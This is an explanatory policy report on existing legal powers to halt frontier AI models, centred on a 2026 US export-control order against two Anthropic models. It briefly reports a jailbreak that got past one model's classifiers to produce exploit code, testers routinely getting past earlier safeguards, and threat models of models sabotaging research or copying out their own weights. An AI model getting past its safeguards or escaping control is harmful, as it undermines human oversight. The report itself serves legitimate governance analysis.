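# Existing legal authority to block a frontier AI training run or deployment

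## What counts as legal power to stop an AI model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Few companies can build one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, counted five to ten in the United States and put the cost of a system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. As these models have become more useful for work such as finding and exploiting software flaws, officials in several countries have had to ask whether they could lawfully stop one.

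A power to block is legal authority to forbid or halt the training or release of a model, backed by a penalty for disobedience. A government is not using such a power when it asks a company to hold a model back, tests the model by agreement, or refuses to buy it, and a bill gives nobody any power until it passes. As of December 2026, none of the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom has a general law requiring developers to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. Each has narrower powers, many of which legislators wrote for other purposes.

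### From training run to published weights

A model begins with a training run, a computation that lasts weeks or months on a large cluster of chips. Most of the computation has traditionally gone into pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model until it predicts the next piece of text across a large part of the internet. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The result is a set of weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) explains that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy.

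To stop a training run, a government would have to make the developer or the owner of the data centre switch off the computation. This is physically simple, but training runs often fail midway and developers restart them from a saved checkpoint, so an order that leaves the saved weights with the company only pauses the work. Deciding when to act is harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous properties, if they arise, will probably arise during training, when developers and regulators will also find them most difficult to assess. A government that waits for firm evidence of danger may well find that the run has ended.

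Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) says that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* says this period usually lasts months. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, objects to safety regimes that rely on a test just before release, because such a test does nothing about a model that sabotages research or copies its own weights to outside computers while only employees are using it. To stop internal deployment, a government would have to forbid a company from running a model on its own machines for its own staff. It would also need a way to learn that the model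 exists, since no customer has seen it.

Developers can release a model in two ways, which differ greatly in how reversible they are. With remote access, customers use the model through a website or a programming interface (an API), while the weights stay on servers that the developer controls. The developer can then end all access by itself, as Anthropic did within hours of receiving a US export-control order in June 2026. But a shutdown does not undo what users have already taken. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that a foreign adversary may need only an API to obtain, for example, code for a missile guidance system. Users can also train another model on the original model's answers to a massive number of questions, a practice called distillation.

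The other way to release a model is to publish its weights. Once outsiders have downloaded them, an order to the developer does not affect their copies, and a government would have to pursue every holder in every country. A legal power to stop an open-weight model therefore has to apply before publication. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* observes that an export control works only on something that "lives in one place". It reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot released a coding model under a permissive licence in the week of the June order, and that another Chinese developer, Z.ai, published the weights of its GLM-5.2 days later. The article concedes that these releases do not prove the Chinese models equal to Anthropic's, but they do limit what any one government can achieve by stopping a single company.

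### Six kinds of authority

The strictest instrument is a licence requirement, a rule that an activity is unlawful until a public body has permitted it. The company has to make its case first, and if the regulator does nothing, the activity stays forbidden. In the United States, for example, the builder of a nuclear reactor needs a permit to construct it and a further licence to operate it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses this comparison to show how approval could work for AI, with separate approvals required before training, before publication of weights and before API access.

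A stop or recall order, by contrast, ends an activity that started out lawful, as when a food-safety agency orders a contaminated batch of baby formula off the shelves. The government has to find the danger and justify acting on it, and if it does nothing, sales continue.

Only these two instruments block directly, because only they make the training or release itself unlawful. A fine for breach of duty doesn't block a model, since the developer can pay it and continue. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, relies on this kind of sanction, a civil penalty that the state's attorney general enforces.

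A power to demand information is weaker still, because it does not by itself let a regulator stop a model. Much of the current law on internal deployment is of this type. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, SB 53 and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models call for developers to provide plans and risk reports on internal use.

Governments can also set conditions as customers. The US government puts clauses on ozone-depleting chemicals into its contracts for refrigerators, but a manufacturer that rejects them can still sell to other customers. Finally, companies can make voluntary agreements with governments. A bakery that promises a health ministry to put less salt in its bread breaks no law if it later changes its mind.

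Any of these weaker powers can still stop a company. A daily fine may cost more than the model earns. Investigators may obtain test results that give another agency grounds to issue a stop order. A settlement can also go further than the penalty in the statute. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, cites several data-security cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, reached settlements that required companies to delete models built with illegally collected data.

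Federal purchasing can have a similar effect if the government uses it aggressively. The memorandum suggests a contract clause that forbids suppliers from publishing any sufficiently advanced model before a safety review. A company could avoid the clause by giving up federal money, but the government might then forbid its other contractors from dealing with that company. The memorandum calls this step novel and aggressive but says it would probably survive in court. The company could still lawfully release its model, but it may have lost the cloud provider that would run it.

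Voluntary agreements cause the most confusion, because a government request usually carries pressure to comply. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up early government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the order keeps this access voluntary and rules out reading it as a licensing requirement. But Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes the same complaint, and cites signs that OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of US companies at the government's request.

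The critics may be right about the effect, but informal pressure still differs greatly in law from a power to block. A company that refuses a request under the order commits no offence by refusing, and officials can penalise it only if they find another law to use. If the company complies, it has no binding decision to challenge in court, so the pressure is harder to contest than a formal block.

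### Six questions to ask of any power

Statutes that seem to do the same thing can differ in ways that determine whether they would work. Several American proposals, none of them law as of December 2026, show the range of these differences.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Representative Ted Lieu, would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to stop an AI model. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would give that power to the Secretary of Commerce. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that under this draft, only a federal judge in Washington could order a suspension, at the Commerce Department's request.

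Under Anthropic's draft, the power to stop a model would require an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Other laws and bills use the amount of computation in training, which is easier to measure but may leave out capable models. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set its threshold at 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's small o1-mini model almost certainly fell below that threshold, although it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They would rather regulate companies based on how much those companies spend on AI research.

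Triggers that refer directly to danger raise a different problem. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two tests. The first is whether a model has a sensitive capability at all, and nearly every frontier model would meet it. The second is whether the model adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere. Far fewer models would meet the second test, but officials would need deep, current knowledge of every rival system to apply it, and Hoefer doubts that the agencies have that knowledge.

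**Which stage does the power cover?** Rep. Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the Kill Switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill apparently would not have covered it. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would cover development, deployment and internal use.

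Legal powers differ in how fast they take effect. American agencies usually make binding rules by publishing a proposal and inviting comments, which is slow. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, can act faster by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once and without a public rule. In August 2022, BIS used such a letter to require the chip maker Nvidia to get a licence to export certain chips to China and Russia.

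The Kill Switch bill would set fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The higher figure comes to about $7.3 billion over a year. A company that expected to earn more than that from a model could choose to pay the fine rather than comply, unless the law also threatened its staff with prosecution.

Shutdown powers differ in whether a court reviews the order before or after it takes effect. In November 2026, a California state agency recommended a shutdown power for imminent catastrophic threats. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect immediately, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Anthropic's draft requires a judge to review the order first. The model would therefore be off during the opening days of a dispute under California's proposal, but still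 running under Anthropic's. Those days matter because a dangerous model would do its damage then if left running, and a harmless one would lose customers if shut off.

### Why governments rely on older statutes

The Institute for Law & AI's short answer, in a memorandum, was that the US government could not track and license frontier models with the powers it already had. Mark and Scher likewise conclude that a federal approval scheme needs a new act of Congress, because American courts expect Congress to give an agency clear authority over questions of great economic and political weight. Congress has not done so. An 18 November survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), still lists the federal proposals for stopping a model as bills or plans. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*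 called the shape of the new Congress's AI effort "as yet unclear".

An official who wants to stop a model has to describe the danger in the terms of an existing statute. Export law requires an export, consumer law an unfair or deceptive practice, and an emergency statute an emergency. AI models often fit these terms poorly. Hoefer notes that export controls developed around discrete transfers of an identifiable item, whereas an API offers a continuous service. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that someone using a model remotely never sees its weights or source code, so it is doubtful that the developer has exported the model to that person.

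Statutes written for other purposes also lack standards for AI. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* warns that unless the government considers broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have only one-off private directives to use, which leave other developers guessing what would trigger the next one. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Some of the industry agrees, at least in principle. Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessment had found unacceptably risky.

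The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, contains rules written for general-purpose models. These rules place duties on the companies that provide such models but do not require a licence. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that only the European Commission enforces them. The Commission supervises providers through its AI Office. In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by agreement with developers, but compulsory powers belong to ministers and to regulators whose remits predate frontier AI.

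Legal authority is most scattered in the United States. The President holds emergency and defence-production powers, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce consumer law, and the Department of War decides whose products the armed forces buy. Within the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with their developers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports.

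## The US export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, BIS used export law to cut off access to an AI model for the first time. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The episode showed that a US agency can take a frontier model offline, but Lutnick withdrew the requirement 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

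### The dispute over Fable's safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so the company gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went on general release. One of its main protections was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation as it happens and stop the model from answering dangerous requests. Anthropic set these classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still not reach anything harmful.

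Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report within three days of the release.

Administration officials say they tried persuasion first. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one official says the administration asked Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter after that failed. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems, which might take a few weeks. Rozenshtein relates a similar account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull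 the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's complaint that the company's reaction to the problem had damaged the government's trust.

Anthropic disputes nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm without specific details of the concern. According to the statement, officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It also said that the US government and AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch,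 and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

Anthropic later published tests in which its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and its first statement had not mentioned the exploit code. The government's technical case is even harder to check. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which carries Bloomberg's report on a copy of the letter, notes that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

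Officials and Anthropic were in effect applying the two tests that Hoefer distinguishes. Officials asked whether a jailbroken Fable 5 could help an attacker, and it could. Anthropic's question was whether it helped an attacker more than models already on the market, and the company's tests suggested it didn't. If the second test is right, the order achieved very little, because a foreign hacker who lost access to Fable 5 on Friday night could have done the same work with GPT-5.5. But an official who had just seen one bypass might reasonably have worried about the next, since Anthropic considered the same underlying model too dangerous for general release without safeguards.

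### From shutdown to restoration

Lutnick ordered Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring the models to any destination, or to any foreign person, wherever located. The requirement took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It kept its other models running.

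Lutnick may have intended this result. According to a reporter's post copied on Backlist, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the ban meant "we can't have the model out", and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." This account comes from a single report, so it is weak evidence. If it is accurate, though, a challenger could argue that Commerce used an export power to stop domestic use, which is not an export.

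Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts meanwhile signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, and that the European Commission warned against discriminatory controls.

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes its main terms. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, to those organisations' foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

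The less protected model became available again first, to a short list of users the government had approved. That sequence makes sense if the concern was who could use the model's cyber abilities. The list also shows that BIS can tailor this kind of control to individual customers.

On 30 June Lutnick announced the end of the controls on both models. His statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, refers to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned to the approved US organisations, and Anthropic continued to discuss wider access with the government.

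The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The most concrete was a new classifier, which according to Anthropic blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also interrupts harmless coding and debugging work more often than before. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

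The other commitments concern future models. Anthropic promised to give government partners early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It also promised to assign technical staff to help test both, report significant jailbreaks quickly, set aside computing power for government research, and work towards a shared voluntary standard for the industry.

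A company that breaks a condition of an export licence commits an offence, but these promises are not licence conditions, because Commerce removed the licence requirement for Fable 5 instead of granting a licence. If Anthropic stopped giving early access next year, it would apparently breach no export rule, and BIS would have to send a new letter to stop a model.

### How an "is informed" letter works

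Commerce acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which implement it. Most export controls begin with a list. BIS adds an entry describing, for example, a type of chip, and anyone who wants to ship that chip to certain countries has to apply for a licence. These entries take time to write, and every company can read them.

Part 744 of the EAR covers dangerous uses and users, so it can apply to goods that aren't on any list. If BIS concludes that there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching a forbidden user, it can tell the seller in writing that a licence is now required, and exporting without one is illegal from then on. The seller has to apply through a BIS website, and the licence requirement lasts until BIS sends another letter revising or cancelling it.

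BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the letter to Anthropic did not go through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce can impose a licence requirement through an "is informed" letter without approval from other departments, but it normally consults the State, Defense and Energy departments before granting a licence. In Anthropic's case, Commerce avoided this slower process by rewriting its own requirement.

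The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with the White House, but Kessler also denied that a phone call had prompted the order. He said the government had evaluated the risk of the model's spread, and that CAISI rather than BIS did such assessments.

The Straits Times reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying the order. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The civil penalty is about $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Commerce can also take away a company's right to export. Anthropic publicly objected to the order but obeyed it the same evening.

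Lutnick named two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The section lists informing a person that a licence is required as an example of such a control. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the regulations when there is an unacceptable risk of its use in, or diversion to, a "military-intelligence end use" or "military-intelligence end user".

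The order covered four kinds of transaction. The first three are sending the model out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, and transferring it within a foreign country, whether physically or electronically. The fourth is the deemed export, which means releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats such a release as an export to that person's home country. For instance, if an engineer from India on a temporary work visa reads a controlled chip design in a Texas office, the employer has exported the design to India.

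Under the EAR, a foreign person is, roughly, a company formed abroad or anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered many of Anthropic's researchers. Rozenshtein pointed out that this might defeat the order's purpose by shutting out some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Commerce lifted this part of the order for Mythos 5 after two weeks, but has not yet lifted it for Fable 5.

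These terms did not forbid Americans from using Fable 5. The order stopped domestic use only because Anthropic couldn't tell its American customers from the others. A developer that verified every customer's immigration status, or that sold only to a few known US organisations, could have kept serving them lawfully. Whether such an order shuts a model down completely therefore depends partly on how the company has built its sign-up system.

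### Is a model "technology"?

The order was lawful as applied to ordinary users only if the EAR covered the models, giving someone access counted as exporting or releasing them, and at least one of Lutnick's two grounds supported a worldwide requirement. Each of these conditions is open to dispute.

The 2018 Act defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item; the EAR use "required" instead of "necessary". A blueprint for a jet engine meets this definition because a manufacturer needs it to build the engine. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, notes that Lutnick never identified the items for which Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were necessary. The firm also says that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The word "models" has been in the EAR's definition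 since at least 1996, long before models of this kind existed.

The weights are a much easier case, and Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export law. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a control-list entry for the weights of the most advanced models as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. If an Anthropic employee on a work visa handled the weights directly, Commerce could plausibly call that a deemed export. The same would be true if Anthropic copied the weights to a server in another country.

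But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so Commerce would need a broader idea of what the technology is to cover them. Rozenshtein suggests that the model's answers might be the technology. If Fable 5 tells a user how to build a tool for breaking into computers, and the EAR control that type of tool, then the answer may be information necessary to develop a controlled item. There is little doubt that Anthropic has released the answer, because the user receives it.

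This theory is attractive but covers only some answers, since something like a soup recipe is not controlled technology. To ban all foreign use on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was the point the two sides disputed. Also, according to the Harvard Law Review, the order covered the models themselves and did not mention individual outputs.

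Anthropic might also have invoked an exception in the EAR for software that is already widely disseminated, since a very large number of people used its product. Commerce could reply that Anthropic had never distributed the software itself, only answers from it. But that reply would be hard to reconcile with Commerce's claim that customers who use the model receive an export of it.

### Is remote access an export?

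For many years BIS treated the use of software over the internet as a service rather than an export. It issued advisory opinions on cloud computing in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and industry has relied on them widely. According to Mondaq, BIS consistently held in them that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter.

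WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes guidance in which BIS reasoned that a provider of computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Anthropic's customers fit the description of that user quite closely.

Two further features of the EAR count against Commerce. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that giving someone only potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology to them. The deemed-export rule also covers source code, which a programmer can read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

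That exclusion matters because Commerce's most likely counterargument is distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this to Claude, so Commerce could argue that giving them access is equivalent to releasing the model. But people can also reconstruct source code from object code, and the EAR still don't treat the transfer of object code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review doubts that distillation should be treated differently.

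Commerce could answer that the analogy is out of date because the old opinions concerned rented computing power and ordinary business software, whereas a frontier model can produce new and dangerous information on request. An agency may reinterpret its regulations, but it usually has to acknowledge the change and explain it, and Lutnick's letter did neither. The claim that access to a model is an export is novel, according to Mondaq.

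Congress has also been considering whether BIS should have this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would authorise BIS to regulate remote access to items under the EAR. The bill had not become law by mid-November. Opponents of the order argue that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had the authority. This alone is weak evidence, since legislators often pass bills to remove a doubt. It is more awkward for the government that, as WilmerHale points out, BIS itself had lobbied for the bill, apparently on the premise that it needed a change in the statute.

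If Commerce's view prevailed, it would apply far beyond one company. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* observes that an export could then occur with both the model and the user inside the United States. A software company in Ohio might need a federal licence to let a visiting Brazilian colleague use a controlled chatbot. Mondaq adds that the same reasoning could cover other cloud products, particularly security tools that find vulnerabilities.

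### A military-intelligence rule for the whole world

Section 744.22 covers foreign military-intelligence services and names specific countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreign person, including those with no connection to military intelligence. Mondaq calls a requirement this broad on these grounds unprecedented.

Commerce's best reply is that the section mentions diversion as well as direct use. An intelligence officer in Moscow could use a front company in Portugal or buy access from someone there. If Anthropic could not tell who was behind an account, any foreign account carried some risk of diversion, and a requirement limited to Russian and Chinese customers would have missed the people it was meant to stop. Mondaq accepts that the models' reported cyber abilities give the concern about foreign intelligence services a factual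 basis.

This argument is too broad, because almost any useful software could reach a Russian officer through a front company. The section requires an unacceptable risk, so BIS presumably has to explain why this product is riskier than others, and the comparison with GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 would matter a great deal. The order also left domestic use alone, although an American officer can lie about his nationality or sell his account.

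Commerce needed only one of its two grounds to hold, and section 4817(b)(1) is not tied to particular countries. But that ground has its own weakness, because the government is supposed to identify a technology as emerging or foundational before controlling it. In a letter of 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 requires and, if not, on what basis it claimed authority to skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding and whether Commerce had evaluated other models against the same standard.

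The order looks most defensible as a temporary measure based on the model's answers. On that view, some answers from a jailbroken Fable 5 are controlled technology. No one outside Anthropic could be confident that its filters would catch them, and even Anthropic could not be sure who was asking. Stopping foreign access until the company repaired the filters would then be a reasonable precaution, and Commerce did lift the controls once the new classifier was ready. This argument does not require treating every conversation with a chatbot as an export of the chatbot. It still depends on a reading of "technology" that Lutnick did not set out in the letter, and BIS's own statement that potential access is not a release would count against it.

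### The Legion suit and the limits on court review

A customer, rather than Anthropic, challenged the order in court. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued the government on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes Legion's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which the company called integral to its platform. Legion also had employees in Canada, so the order applied to its own staff.

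Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. It also invoked a protection for "informational materials" in the separate statute on emergency economic sanctions. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored international access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

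The Export Control Reform Act would have been a serious obstacle if Legion had continued its challenge. People who challenge a federal agency normally rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside a decision if the agency failed to follow the right procedure, consider the evidence or give a sensible explanation. But the Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. § 4821) exempts the government's export-control functions from the main provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, including those on public comment and judicial review.

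Anthropic's most forceful complaints were that the order rested on thin evidence, came without reasons and held Fable 5 to a standard that no rival could meet. These would be strong arguments in an ordinary case, but a court applying the exemption could not set the order aside as arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, even if it agreed with all of them.

A company could still argue that an order violates free speech or due process, because Congress did not exempt export controls from the Constitution. A court may also hear a claim that an agency acted wholly outside the powers Congress gave it (an ultra vires claim). In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the federal appeals court in Washington allowed such a claim under an earlier export statute, even though that statute declared the Commerce Secretary's decision final.

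In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court held that such a claim can succeed only if the agency went entirely beyond its delegated powers and violated a specific prohibition in a statute. The Court said these claims rarely succeed. An agency that chose a doubtful reading of an ambiguous word will usually win.

One argument against the June order is that remote access isn't an export. Under this test, a judge might well defer to BIS on that question, because the Act leaves the meaning of "export" partly to the agency. The argument that Commerce skipped the identification process in section 4817 seems more promising, because Congress itself prescribed that process. It would still fail if the court found that section 744.22(b) independently supported the order.

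A company could also ignore the letter and raise the same points as a defence in a criminal trial, where the government must prove that an export took place. The company would get a full hearing on the meaning of "export", but its executives would risk prison if the argument failed.

The other obstacle to a ruling is timing, since the controls ended a week after Legion sued. Courts can sometimes decide a dispute that is already over if it could happen to the same party again and would always end too quickly for a ruling, but Legion did not pursue this. As a result, no court has decided whether a hosted model is technology under the EAR, whether remote access to one is an export, whether section 744.22(b) can support a worldwide requirement, or whether Commerce has to identify a model as an emerging technology before it sends a letter. A customer's right to bring such a case is also unsettled.

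### What BIS has done since June

BIS has not given up the power. Kessler told the House committee in July that BIS had "tools at our disposal" against developers who stay outside the voluntary programme in Executive Order 14409, so developers who take part do so with the June letter in mind. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government was making major policy in private letters to single companies instead of through rules that apply to everyone. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, also spoke of export controls as a way to rein in the laboratories (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

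The export regulations, by contrast, no longer contain a published control written for AI models. On 19 November BIS put into force an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control-list entry for model weights. That entry had remained in the regulations, unenforced, for a year and a half.

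BIS could still send another letter, because an "is informed" letter under section 744.22(b) can cover any item subject to the EAR, even one without its own entry on the list. Removing the entry makes such letters more important, since they are now the easiest way for BIS to control a model. It may also make them slightly harder to defend, because a challenger could ask why BIS deleted its only rule on model weights if it considers weights so sensitive.

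The November rule also bears on the dispute over remote access. It requires a licence for exporting advanced chips when the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, among others. WilmerHale reads it as a significant exception to BIS's old guidance on cloud computing, and Commerce could cite it to show that the bureau's position has changed. But the rule still depends on the shipment of a chip or server, and restricts what the owner may do with it. When a customer abroad sends a question to Claude, the only item Anthropic transfers is the answer.

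Mayer Brown suggests that BIS instead publish a temporary entry for models above a stated technical threshold, using 0Y521, the control-list category for newly sensitive items. Developers would then know in advance what triggers a control. Anthropic has meanwhile put later models on general sale, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model as available on Anthropic's own platform and the three big American clouds. No second letter to a model developer has become public, but BIS sends these letters privately, and the first became public because Anthropic announced it.

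## Government testing before release in the US and UK

BIS needs a reason to think a model is dangerous before it sends a letter, and that reason will often come from testing. Government specialists in the United States and the United Kingdom test new models before release, but only with the developers' consent, and they cannot forbid a release. In June 2026, though, OpenAI held back a model for about two weeks because the US government asked it to, and critics now argue that the government licenses frontier models without a licensing law.

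### Testing by agreement

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and does not regulate companies. CAISI's first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk. CAISI has since renegotiated both to match the Trump administration's priorities, and on 5 May 2026 it announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

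NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines agreements that give CAISI access to models before their public release and let it keep testing them afterward. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

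Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with safeguards weakened or removed. If a tester asks an ordinary chatbot to plan an attack on a water company's computers, it may refuse, and the tester learns little about what the model could do for someone who had found a jailbreak.

CAISI shares its findings with the developer and the rest of the government. NIST says the agreements drive "voluntary product improvements", and CAISI has no authority of its own to require changes. If it found that a model could hack into a bank, it could warn the company and BIS, but no statute lets it order the company to delay release.

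The British government set up AISI in November 2023 inside its science and technology department, and said at the time that the institute was not a regulator. AISI gets early access to models because companies agree to provide it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

An evaluation from 2024 shows that a bad result has little legal effect. In November of that year, the two institutes, under their earlier names, published joint results on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development before Anthropic released it in October, and had also tried to get around its safeguards. The American team found that publicly known jailbreaks worked in most cases, and the British team also routinely got past the safeguards. Anthropic kept the model on sale, and neither institute could have forced it to withdraw the model. Jailbreaks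 mattered less then because that model was much less capable at hacking than Mythos 5.

Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials told AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

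CAISI had no legal powers before these changes and still has none, but the changes make it harder for anyone outside the government to check whether a request to delay a model is based on test results.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

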